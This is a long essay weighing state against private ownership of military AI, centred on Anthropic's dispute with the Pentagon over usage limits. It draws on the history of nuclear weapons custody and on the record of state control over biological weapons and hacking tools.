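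The interwar critics mostly feared that private companies would sell too many weapons, while the Pentagon complained that Anthropic would not sell it everything it wanted. Taking over an arms maker in the 1930s might have removed a commercial motive for war, but taking over an AI company today to get rid of its usage policy would remove a limit on what the military could do.

### Does public command require public ownership?

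The moral premise of the custody argument is about who decides to use force. It supports giving an elected government authority over how military AI is used, but it doesn't obviously require the government to own the model. Democracies have long sent soldiers to war with privately made rifles without giving the manufacturer a say in the fighting. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause follows the same principle.

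Supporters of custody can reply that command means little if the owner can alter the system or withhold it. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Torenberg (2026) imagines a company that builds the atomic bomb in 1945. The company offers President Truman a bomb with a switch that disarms it over any population centre, but keeps an arsenal whose switches it can disable. Truman would have custody of a bomb and formal command over it, but could not use it as he chose. Torenberg concludes that the US government is the best available holder of such power, though he does not call for nationalising AI companies.

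The Nye Committee took the case of Bethlehem, a steel and shipbuilding company, as evidence that the government would be at its suppliers' mercy in another war. The government needed ships from Bethlehem during the First World War. Bethlehem's profits on the contracts averaged about 22 per cent of cost, and the government later sued it for fraud over the prices. A court-appointed official found no fraud. He reasoned that the government had no power to compel an unwilling company, so it had to accept Bethlehem's terms or go without.

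But the official also found that seizing Bethlehem's plants would not have helped, because the government needed the company's organisation. Seizing an AI company poses the same problem, since its researchers could resign the next day.

The reply is only partly true of Claude. Anthropic has no kill switch for a deployed copy, but it can train refusals into a model before delivery and decline to supply the next one. To overcome both, the government would need the right to alter the model and receive later versions, as well as people capable of altering it. Ownership would bring those rights, but a contract or statute might too. The danger of hollow command is therefore a good reason for the state to want more than an "any lawful use" clause, but it does not prove that the state must own the company.

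## The case for private ownership

Someone can want elected officials to command the armed forces and still want private companies to own the AI those forces use. Defenders of private ownership disagree about the vendor veto, a supplier's power to forbid or block a use that the government considers lawful. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, thinks companies should build AI and leave every decision about its lawful use to the state. Anthropic thinks a company may sell a model to the military and still refuse some uses.

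In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, asks whether a state is truly sovereign if a private firm can limit its use of a decisive military technology. He also asks whether the people can remain sovereign if the government uses that technology without limits. Luckey worries mostly about the state's sovereignty, and Anthropic's supporters mostly about the people's.

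### Why companies should build it

Adam Thierer makes the economic case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which companies try different ideas and competition shows which ones work. If the government owned AI systems, even in part, officials would instead choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer therefore rejects Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of the large AI companies, and prefers to deal with AI's risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

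His argument is about the whole economy and fits the military less well, because a defence ministry decides what to buy no matter who owns the factory. But rival companies can still try things the ministry hasn't thought of. The argument doesn't support a vendor veto, since a government that insists on "any lawful use" can still let companies compete over everything else.

Luckey makes a more military version of this argument. In a May interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), he criticised "cost-plus" contracts, which pay a contractor's costs plus a percentage, so the contractor earns more when the work is slow and expensive. Anduril instead develops weapons with its own money and sells the finished product. Luckey said the company put $900 million into the Fury, an autonomous fighter jet that first flew 556 days after Anduril signed the contract. The Fury is only one success, and Luckey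 has a commercial interest in promoting it.

Luckey also said that his model does not work for every technology. No company could build nuclear weapons on speculation and then look for a buyer. A private laboratory that developed defences against biological weapons would have a horrible incentive, because an outbreak would increase its sales. He wants the government involved in both. If frontier AI resembles those technologies more than it resembles a fighter jet, his reasoning would count against leaving it to companies.

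### Luckey's democratic argument

Luckey opposes the vendor veto because voters choose the people who decide how the country uses force but do not choose company executives. He argues that a contract banning a lawful use lets executives make part of that decision, so companies should accept whatever the law and elected leaders allow. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who disagrees wants a "corporatocracy". His example was Google, which in 2018 left Project Maven, then a programme for analysing drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested.

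He also argues that no supplier can write a limit that needs no interpretation. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone has to decide whether that covers protecting a ship during an attack on somebody else, or stationing a carrier group off a hostile coast. Gizmodo quotes him calling such terms "moral minefields". This is a good point, and it applies to Anthropic's two limits, since neither "mass surveillance" nor "autonomous" has an obvious boundary.

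The word "lawful" needs interpreting too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan. Discussing the clause in a March podcast from the Hoover Institution (2026), he said that, in practice, the administration decides what is lawful until a court stops it. Luckey could reply that elected officials should interpret the law, but then the officials whose conduct the law is supposed to limit also decide what it means, at least at first.

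Luckey's principle goes further than the "any lawful use" clause. He says he will follow the government on whom he "can and cannot sell to". Governments often forbid companies to sell weapons to particular countries. Forcing a company to sell is much less common, but Luckey seems to accept that too, since he cited President Truman's order taking over the railways. According to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he would have reacted even more forcefully to Anthropic than the Pentagon did. An owner who cannot turn down a customer has given up much of what ownership usually means. Anduril sells autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, so Luckey is not a neutral judge of companies that refuse to.

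### Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson thinks Luckey is right about democracy, but in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* he makes an argument that doesn't depend on it. He calls it "much more basic and brutal". It runs roughly as follows:

1. Law works only where somebody can enforce it. Thompson calls international law "fake" because nobody can enforce it against powerful states.
2. Some weapons change who can force whom. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons.
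3. AI is becoming a capability of that kind. Amodei himself said in January 2026 that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".
4. A company that controls such a capability, and insists on the final say over its use, is building a power base that could rival the US military.
5. No state will tolerate a rival of that kind.
6. Anthropic must therefore leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

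The third premise relies on an offhand comparison by Amodei. He was talking about what America should let an adversary buy, and he didn't say that his own company resembled a private nuclear arsenal. Thompson acknowledges that he takes the remark more literally, and he accepts that today's models do not rival the military. The argument is a fair challenge to Amodei, who expects AI to become enormously powerful, but anyone who doubts that forecast has much less reason to accept the conclusion.

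Noah Smith accepts Thompson's argument because he thinks a state must keep its monopoly on force. In Noahpinion he points out that Americans may own guns but not tanks with working cannon. He doesn't think competition between AI companies would solve the problem. If several executives each controlled a superintelligent AI, he argues, they would rule as "warlords" and the government would become just another organisation beneath them. Smith thinks Anthropic can only submit to the state or try to overthrow it. But he also notes that the public may own cars, even though a driver can kill a crowd with one, because the economy depends on them. The same reasoning could support private ownership of AI.

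Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, warned that the government will nationalise Silicon Valley's technology if the industry takes away people's jobs and also appears to fail the military (Fortune, 2026). This is advice to companies about avoiding a takeover, and it doesn't show that a takeover would be right.

Robert Wiblin (2026), host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, makes the same complaint about Thompson. He thinks Thompson may well be right about how powerful states behave, but that Thompson goes from predicting the behaviour to telling people to accept it. This criticism is mostly fair. Thompson says he does not want the government to destroy Anthropic, but he also says the company "needs to align itself with that reality".

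Wiblin also argues that the theory doesn't fit what the government did. Officials who feared private power on a nuclear scale would have tried to restrain the whole industry, asked Congress for new laws and stopped designs from leaking to China. Instead they punished one company and signed contracts with its competitors. This objection was strong when Wiblin recorded it in March, but it is a little weaker now because officials later restricted access to two of Anthropic's models out of concern about what the models could do.

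In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He argues that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI is more like industrialisation, which changed the whole economy and also produced terrible new weapons. Governments responded to industrialisation by banning or regulating particular weapons and uses, without claiming the right to run every factory.

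Thompson's conclusion is also too mild for his premises. If Anthropic signed an "any lawful use" clause, it would still own the models, employ the people who make them and decide what to train next. If those models could rival the US military, a contract would offer little protection, and a worried government would want the weights. The argument from power therefore supports private ownership only while AI remains weak enough for the state to trust a contract, and supports state custody after that.

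### Why a company may refuse

Anthropic's own reasons are that Claude is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law has fallen behind what AI makes possible. Amodei does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote in his February statement that they "may prove critical" to national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but he said the department did not accept. He wrote that the department was entitled to choose other contractors. Anthropic was therefore claiming a right to sell on its own terms or not at all, which is a narrower claim than a right to direct the military.

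Ball defends that right as a matter of property and contract. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, he points out that military suppliers routinely set limits. A satellite company may rule out service in certain countries, and a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. He distinguishes technical limits, such as "This jet is not certified above a certain altitude," from policy limits, such as "you may not fly this jet above a certain altitude." Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons looks more like a technical limit, because it rests on what Claude can do, while its limit on surveillance is much closer to a policy limit.

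Ball concedes that the military probably shouldn't agree to policy limits and that companies probably shouldn't ask for them. But no law forbids them, and both the Biden and Trump administrations accepted Anthropic's. So he is defending Anthropic's freedom to propose the terms more than the terms themselves. In the Hoover podcast he added that, if the limits mattered so much, Anthropic should have refused to sell the military anything until Congress had written them into law.

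Ball objects to the punishment of Anthropic. He imagines the Pentagon asking Google for everyone's search data and threatening to blacklist the company if it refuses. He sees no difference in principle between that threat and the one against Anthropic. Owners who cannot refuse a deal do not really own what they are selling, even if the government pays them. Ball thinks the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract and said why. It could have kept Anthropic's limits from reaching it through other suppliers by writing a procurement rule that forbade contractors to accept such terms for classified AI work.

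He also warns against assuming that democratic control means government control. He worries less about private companies than about an unrestrained executive, because companies have no monopoly on legitimate violence. Thompson would reply that powerful enough AI might give companies the means of violence anyway. Their real disagreement is probably about the future of the technology more than about property.

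Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders see much less at stake. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, they describe the clash as a normal negotiation in which either side could walk away, and say that only the Pentagon's threats were out of place. They call Anthropic's stance "primarily posturing" because a reputation for being trustworthy attracts customers. They also think the Pentagon can reasonably want products without ethical limits, since it buys tanks and hand grenades.

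This view depends on the Pentagon having other suppliers. Schneier and Sanders say the leading models are so similar that users prefer the best one to the second, third or tenth best only about six times in ten. But that figure measures users' general preferences, and a model that is nearly as good at answering ordinary questions may be much worse at analysing intelligence. According to Ball's paraphrase, Hegseth said the department used Claude because it was the best.

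### Declining to sell and commanding an army

Wiblin replies to Luckey that "believing in democracy" can mean two different things. It can mean that elected leaders command the military, which Anthropic accepts, or that citizens must help those leaders with whatever they ask, which few supporters of democracy believe. A company that declines a contract gives soldiers no orders, and the government can still do the work without it. Wiblin associates a state whose offers nobody may refuse with China and North Korea.

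Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll on whether AI companies should be able to limit what the military does with their products. Almost twice as many Americans favoured such limits as favoured unrestricted military use. That is a problem for critics of Anthropic who claim to speak for the public. But the alternative in the question, as Wiblin reports it, was use without any limits, so the poll is weak evidence about whether people would prefer Congress to set them.

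Refusing to sell to the military is easy to defend, but Anthropic sold with conditions, and conditions are harder to separate from command. A company that sells the army ten thousand trucks and reserves the right to rule out certain roads has some say over where the army goes, especially once the army has scrapped its old trucks, while a company that refuses to sell has none. The elected officials who oversee the military agreed to the deal, which answers much of Luckey's complaint. If their successors regret it, it will matter a great deal whether they can get out of it.

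Four hard cases show how far Luckey's position and Anthropic's can each go.

### When there is only one supplier

If only one company can provide what the military needs, that company comes close to deciding what the military can do when it refuses. Patel generally supports Anthropic, but he agrees that if a single entity could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and nobody could catch up, it should not be a private company. He says he differs from people like Thompson mainly because he expects many companies to stay competitive.

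Luckey's position is not much stronger when there is only one supplier. An "any lawful use" clause binds a company that signs it, but a sole supplier can refuse to sign, demand an enormous price or stop making new models. To be sure of supply, the state would need the power to compel the company or the ability to make the models itself. Both versions of private ownership therefore depend on competition between suppliers.

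For a while in early 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Ball rightly said this was "not a fact of physics", since the department had agreements with eight companies by May. That makes Anthropic's refusal easier to defend, but it doesn't remove Smith's fear, because several powerful companies could still be too strong for the state even if they competed fiercely.

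### A cut-off during an operation

Patel asks his readers to imagine a future Democratic administration negotiating with Elon Musk for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Musk wants the right to cancel if he decides that the military is using Starlink in a war Congress has not authorised. Patel thinks no military can give a supplier a "kill switch" over something its operations rely on, even if the condition sounds reasonable, as this one does. For that reason, he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms if he had been defence secretary.

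Nobody has shown that Anthropic wanted such a switch. Ball doubts the claim that it threatened to withdraw Claude during operations, and Wiblin says the contract did not allow Anthropic to cut off access suddenly. Unlike a company that runs its own satellites or data centres, Anthropic also could not have shut down a copy already in place.

A company's right to refuse should let it decline the next contract but not stop a service halfway through an operation, because that could kill people who had no part in the dispute. Anthropic more or less accepts this, since Amodei promised a smooth transition to another supplier and said Claude would remain available for as long as that required. But if the military broke one of the two limits during the transition, Anthropic would have to either keep supplying Claude or claim the power to cut it off, which Patel objects to.

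Luckey's principle allows the military to use a system for anything lawful, but it does not oblige the supplier to keep the system running. Even a supplier with no moral objection may go bankrupt or abandon the product, so the military needs a separate promise of continued service.

### Lawful surveillance on a new scale

Some surveillance has been legal for years but took too much work to apply to everyone. In the Hoover Institution podcast, Ball gave the example of weather apps that track their users' phones and sell the location data. US agencies can buy such data and combine it with other records, and much of national security law does not count this as surveillance. Until recently, agencies needed human analysts to interpret the data, so they did this only for important targets, but AI makes it possible to do it for everyone.

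Patel estimates that using AI to process footage from America's security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumes 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the small units of data that a model processes) per frame, and a price of ten cents per million tokens. If prices fell tenfold each year, as he expects, the annual cost would be about $300 million two years later. The estimate leaves out the expense and legal difficulty of getting the footage, neither of which depends on the AI.

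Mass surveillance is the hardest case for Luckey. His argument rests on elected officials making the decisions, but Congress wrote the relevant laws before anyone could analyse data on this scale, so its silence doesn't mean it chose to allow the practice. The Pentagon says it has no intention of conducting mass surveillance, but the dispute may depend on how each side defines the term, according to another Fortune (2026) report. Patel doubts that any government would call its own programme "mass surveillance", and he points to the secret legal reasoning behind the bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

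Anthropic has the better moral argument here, but its refusal may not achieve much because another company can take the contract. Schneier and Sanders note that the Pentagon already has dozens of open-weight models, and Patel expects such models to be good enough for mass surveillance by about 2028. Anthropic can delay mass surveillance and draw attention to it, but cannot prevent it.

Thompson, Ball, Patel, and Schneier and Sanders all say that the lasting answer is legislation. Thompson, the harshest critic of Anthropic among them, admits to "tremendous discomfort" about AI surveillance and wants new laws and stronger oversight. Ball agrees in principle but calls the idea of passing a law "increasingly a joke" in today's America, which he thinks is why people try to make policy through contracts. If he is right about Congress, the choice for the next few years is between limits set by a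 company and no limits, and Luckey's appeal to elected lawmakers offers little help.

### A defect that only the supplier knows about

Suppose a developer discovers that its model sometimes mistakes ambulances for military trucks in bad light, and the customer's tests have missed it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not "knowingly provide a product" that endangers American troops and civilians. Even people who reject every other kind of developer veto might accept a refusal to supply an unsafe model, because it resembles an engineer's refusal to certify an unsafe aircraft.

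Luckey's position fails here if it gives officials authority without information. An officer who may use the model for anything lawful can't weigh a danger nobody has mentioned. The clause doesn't require the supplier to disclose it, and a company afraid of losing the contract has a reason to keep quiet. Luckey said in his Hoover Institution interview that engineers can build AI for fighter jets that responds exactly the same way every time, but he distinguished such systems from large language models, so his reassurance doesn't cover models like Claude.

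Anthropic's claim to special knowledge supports a duty to disclose what it knows, and perhaps a right to withhold a model it considers unsafe, but not a veto over a model that the military has already accepted knowing the facts. The military might have good reasons to accept the risk of a known defect, for example because the alternative is an older system that makes more mistakes. A supplier might also present a moral objection as a technical one, and the Pentagon would struggle to tell the difference because it can test a model's behaviour only from outside.

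## Whether state control of dangerous technology prevented misuse

Palmer Luckey wants companies to build most of America's weapons, but he makes an exception for nuclear bombs, and hardly anyone in the debate disagrees. In the 81 years since the first test, no company, criminal gang or terrorist group has exploded an atomic bomb. Supporters of state custody credit governments, which kept the bombs and bomb material out of private hands. That is plausible, but other factors could explain it, and governments have done worse with biological weapons and hacking tools.

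### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project and still held the bombs, the factories and the secrets when the war ended. In August 1946 Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act*, which transferred them all to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The president chose the five commissioners, and the Senate had to approve them.

The Commission became the owner of all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. Fissionable material meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that can release large amounts of energy through a nuclear chain reaction. Previous owners received compensation. Only the Commission could own plants that produced the material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Companies could run the Commission's plants under contract and mine uranium ore, but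 they needed a licence to sell or ship the ore.

Congress made it a crime to make, transfer or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authorisation. The Commission itself could build bombs only with the president's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material, which removed one of the usual reasons for inventing such things privately.

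The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secrecy the default. "Restricted data" meant all information about making or using atomic weapons and producing fissionable material, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. A new idea about bomb design was therefore secret from the moment a physicist had it. Anyone who passed on such data to harm the United States could face life imprisonment or death. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the 1946 law and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a programme to restrict information.

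Congress deliberately chose a civilian custodian. It had rejected an earlier bill, drafted with the Army's help, because the bill seemed to give the military too much power. The new act let the president have weapons delivered to the armed forces "from time to time", but otherwise they stayed with the Commission. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that this passage covers only who holds the weapons, not who may use them, though many people cite it as the legal basis for the president's power to launch them.

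### How the bombs passed to the military

The armed forces wanted the weapons back almost immediately. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes a debate over custody in New Mexico in May 1948. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that the bombs were complex and needed skilled civilians to inspect, test and maintain them. The next day General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the services' joint atomic weapons organisation, said that the bombs had to be ready in an emergency under a single military command, and that the men who would use them in battle could rely on them only if they had handled, assembled and repaired them.

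Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, concludes from the journals of David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, that he wanted the Commission to keep the bombs partly because he thought the military "more or less crazy-eager" to use them. In 1947, early in the dispute, the United States had only enough fissile material for 13 bombs. None was in a usable state, and preparing an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have taken weeks.

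The Commission then gradually lost custody of the weapons. The dates below come from Wellerstein and from a Commission paper that the White House aide Belk forwarded to President Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961 (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*).

| Date | What the president decided |
|---|---|
| June 1950 | Truman gave the military 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear cores, for training |
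| April 1951 | Truman put a small number of complete bombs in military hands, for stationing on Guam, without first consulting the Commission |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower gave the military enough cores to match the assemblies it already held |
| August 1955 | Eisenhower left the most powerful bombs, those above 600 kilotons, with the Commission |
| April 1956 | Eisenhower approved the automatic transfer of the whole stockpile in an emergency |
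| 1959 | Eisenhower gave the military full control of all the weapons at its bases, including the most powerful |
| 1960–61 | Eisenhower's transfers left the Commission with less than 10 per cent of the stockpile |

By Wellerstein's figures, the United States had about 1,000 nuclear bombs when Eisenhower took office in 1953, and the Commission held all but a few dozen. When he left in 1961, the country had about 18,000, and the military held 90 per cent. The Commission still held roughly 1,800, more than the entire 1953 stockpile, so the military gained mainly because the arsenal grew and most of the new bombs went to the armed forces. The Commission's share was also partly nominal, because from June 1956 it could appoint military officers as its "custodians".

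Wellerstein gives three causes, which he thinks reinforced one another. As the Cold War worsened and the Soviet Union got the bomb, presidents wanted weapons they could use quickly. The Commission also lost its will to resist. Lilienthal believed that a new agency's first years would fix its powers and fought hard for custody, while later commissioners trusted the military more or thought the dispute no longer mattered. Finally, early bombs had a removable core that civilians could store separately, but later ones had sealed cores and were harder to separate from the missiles and aircraft that carried them. Wellerstein doesn't put too much weight on this last cause, because designers could have kept the cores separable if anyone had insisted on civilian custody.

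He is unsure whether civilian custody did any good. The Commission didn't keep the arsenal to a reasonable size and could not have guaranteed that the military would never get out of control. But he thinks Truman and Lilienthal were right to distrust the military's enthusiasm, and he suspects that a more casual attitude could have led to disaster in Europe or Asia. That suspicion is a reasonable guess about events that didn't happen.

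All of these bombs were in state custody throughout. Officials agreed that no company should have them, but argued for more than a decade about who should have them.

### Civilian control and coded locks

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the standard account of this struggle, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes "assertive" control, in which civilians keep a physical or technical hold on the weapons, from "delegative" control, in which they rely on officers to follow orders. The book's chapters place the change from assertive to delegative control in 1953–58 and the return of assertive control in 1959–62. According to War on the Rocks, other nuclear powers have also alternated between the two.

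Leaders go back and forth on who should hold nuclear weapons because their demands conflict. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe three: the weapons should always be available, even after a surprise attack; they should never go off by accident or without authority; and civilians should control them far more tightly than ordinary weapons. A bomb in a civilian vault is safe from a reckless general, but it may be useless if an attack has just destroyed Washington.

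In 1957 Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president in time. Between his administration and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders had such authority. Feaver and Geers explain that advance authority is useful only if the commander has everything needed to issue a valid launch order, so a commander who broke the president's conditions could still issue an order that looked genuine to everybody below. Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground.

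American inspectors found a nuclear-armed aircraft on a German runway with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine, who said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission. One inspector told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead. Chet Holifield, who chaired Congress's joint committee on atomic energy, later raised the committee's concern about this kind of "technical custody" at a hearing documented in the National Security Archive.

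In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. In a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do: stop a single psychotic individual, satisfy the law on American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or make a stolen bomb useless. Wiesner expected the available locks to help against psychotic individuals and deter unauthorised use by troops, but warned that they could not yet defeat a thief with time to work around them. Fitting them would take until August 1964 and cost about $23 million.

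A lock on a missile gives civilians control only if they also control the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 crews unlocked their Minuteman missiles with a code of eight zeros, which they all knew. The military told Congress it had never used such a code, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) replied by citing the 1973 technical manual, which gives zeros as the normal setting, and a launch checklist with no step for entering any other code.

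His best evidence is the Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, which describes removing the code from the control centres to end their "independent launch capability". Until then, the crews probably could have launched without a code from above, whatever the switches showed. The Air Force changed the system so that one crew member could sleep on duty. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) notes that these panels were a different system from permissive action links, so the story doesn't mean that Kennedy's locks had trivial codes.

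### Private companies return in 1954

The US government's monopoly on peaceful nuclear technology lasted only eight years. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that by 1954 officials feared Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake America in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence and opened up much of the technical information, but the government still owned the fuel and lent it out. In 1964 Congress let companies own the fuel too, and from 1973 it required private ownership of fuel for power reactors, while keeping the ban on private nuclear weapons.

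The new act also gave the Commission three conflicting jobs: building weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. A state custodian, like a company, can have interests of its own. In 1956, for example, the Commission approved an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, in Michigan, although its own panel of safety experts had reservations. Walker and Wellock conclude that by putting weapons and promotion first, the Commission gradually damaged public confidence in its safety work.

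Private companies have owned nuclear fuel for decades without anyone making a bomb from it. But most reactor fuel is only slightly enriched and won't explode like a bomb, so Congress gave up ownership of the less dangerous material. Even so, the state did not need to own everything nuclear to keep bombs out of private hands.

### Four meanings of "prevented misuse"

People who say that state custody prevented misuse may mean any of four things:

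- No private use: nobody outside a government used the weapon.
- No theft or spread: materials, designs and tools did not reach people or countries that were not supposed to have them.
- No accident: the weapon did not harm anyone by mistake.
- No wrongful use by the state: the government that held the weapon did not misuse it.

A government might succeed at one of these and fail badly at another. Nuclear weapons have the longest record, but biological weapons and hacking tools are useful comparisons because governments guarded them too.

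### Private use

No non-state group has used a nuclear weapon, but state control has a much worse record with other weapons. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Armies had developed nerve agents and kept them in their custody, but that did not stop a rich cult with trained chemists from making its own. Aum was also interested in nuclear weapons but never came close to obtaining one.

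In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist. The government later cleared him and paid him $5.8 million in a settlement. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

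There is good reason to doubt the FBI's conclusion that Ivins was responsible. A National Research Council committee that reviewed the FBI's science in 2011 found the genetic evidence consistent with the spores having come from a flask in his care, but said that the science alone could not establish their origin. If the FBI was right, state custody gave a trusted government scientist access to the anthrax he took and used to kill people. Even if the FBI was wrong, the letters contained the Ames strain, which circulated mainly among research laboratories, many of them working for the government.

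### Theft and spread

Scientists were the first to keep atomic bomb research secret, before the government asked them to. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others in the United States began withholding papers on nuclear fission. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had decided from faulty measurements that it would not, and they spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American results. This is evidence that private restraint can slow the spread of a weapon. However, the secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist, who noticed that the papers had stopped and guessed why.

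State secrecy failed early in the nuclear age. Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist at Los Alamos, worked under some of the tightest security the American government had ever imposed, yet he gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy.

The most serious suspected loss of bomb material in America involved a private company. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel in Apollo, Pennsylvania, from highly enriched uranium that it leased from the Atomic Energy Commission. A 1965 inventory revealed a shortage. Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair* reports that investigators confirmed the next year that 178 kilograms of uranium-235 were missing, and could not attribute about 94 kilograms of that to known processing losses. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough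 for a bomb. NUMEC paid for the missing material but maintained that processing losses could explain all of it.

Many officials suspected that the uranium had gone to Israel's nuclear weapons programme. Congress's auditors said in 1978 that they could not tell whether it had, and complained that the CIA and FBI had withheld documents. Two former officials of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Victor Gilinsky and Mattson, reached a firmer conclusion after seeing much more evidence. Gilinsky said the circumstantial evidence supported the view that the uranium "ended up in Israel", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010). Mattson calls the evidence of a diversion "strong but not incontrovertible". Memos discussed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists show that senior officials also found the CIA's case strong. The Justice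 Department never charged NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro.

The NUMEC case is the best argument in the nuclear record against private possession, but the state owned the uranium, wrote the accounting rules and carried out the inspections. State ownership did not keep the uranium in Apollo, and Commission staff admitted in 1966 that their system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might miss a deliberate diversion.

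A.Q. Khan's network did far more to spread nuclear weapons technology. Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the 1970s for a Dutch engineering contractor to Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. He took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, back to Pakistan with lists of companies that made the parts. Pakistan then gave him a state laboratory. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also received a warhead design. In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and the following February Khan confessed on Pakistani television. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

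Khan's first theft was from a private contractor, and private workshops and traders in several countries supplied his customers. This supports tighter control of companies. But what he sold came largely from a government weapons programme that he ran. Either Pakistan's leaders knew about the sales and the state was spreading nuclear weapons technology, or the state had lost control of its own laboratory. Khan later withdrew his confession, and outsiders still disagree about how much the leaders knew.

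Software is even easier to lose. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that almost certainly came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed only a month before. On 12 May an attack called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, scrambling files and demanding a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

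Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Of these cases, this one is the closest to the theft of a model's weights, because a stolen copy works as well as the original and the owner may not notice the theft. The NSA is also about as secretive and well funded as any government custodian could be.

### Accidents

No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, but the United States came very close. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. As one bomb fell, all but one of its safety mechanisms failed or operated as they would in an attack. Blair describes a cruder safeguard at missile silos. If instruments indicated that a missile was about to launch itself, a security team would park a truck on the silo lid, hoping it would fall in and crush the missile. He also cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents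 involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Many were equipment faults, so the total probably overstates the danger.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Years later a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak. State custody did not prevent the accident, and it allowed officials to deny the cause until President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

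No company has run a comparable weapons programme, so it is hard to say whether companies would have been more careful. Nuclear power allows a rough comparison. A private utility ran the Three Mile Island plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, and the Soviet state ran Chernobyl, where the 1986 accident was far worse. Two accidents don't prove much, but they don't support the idea that state ownership makes a dangerous technology safer.

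### Wrongful use by the state

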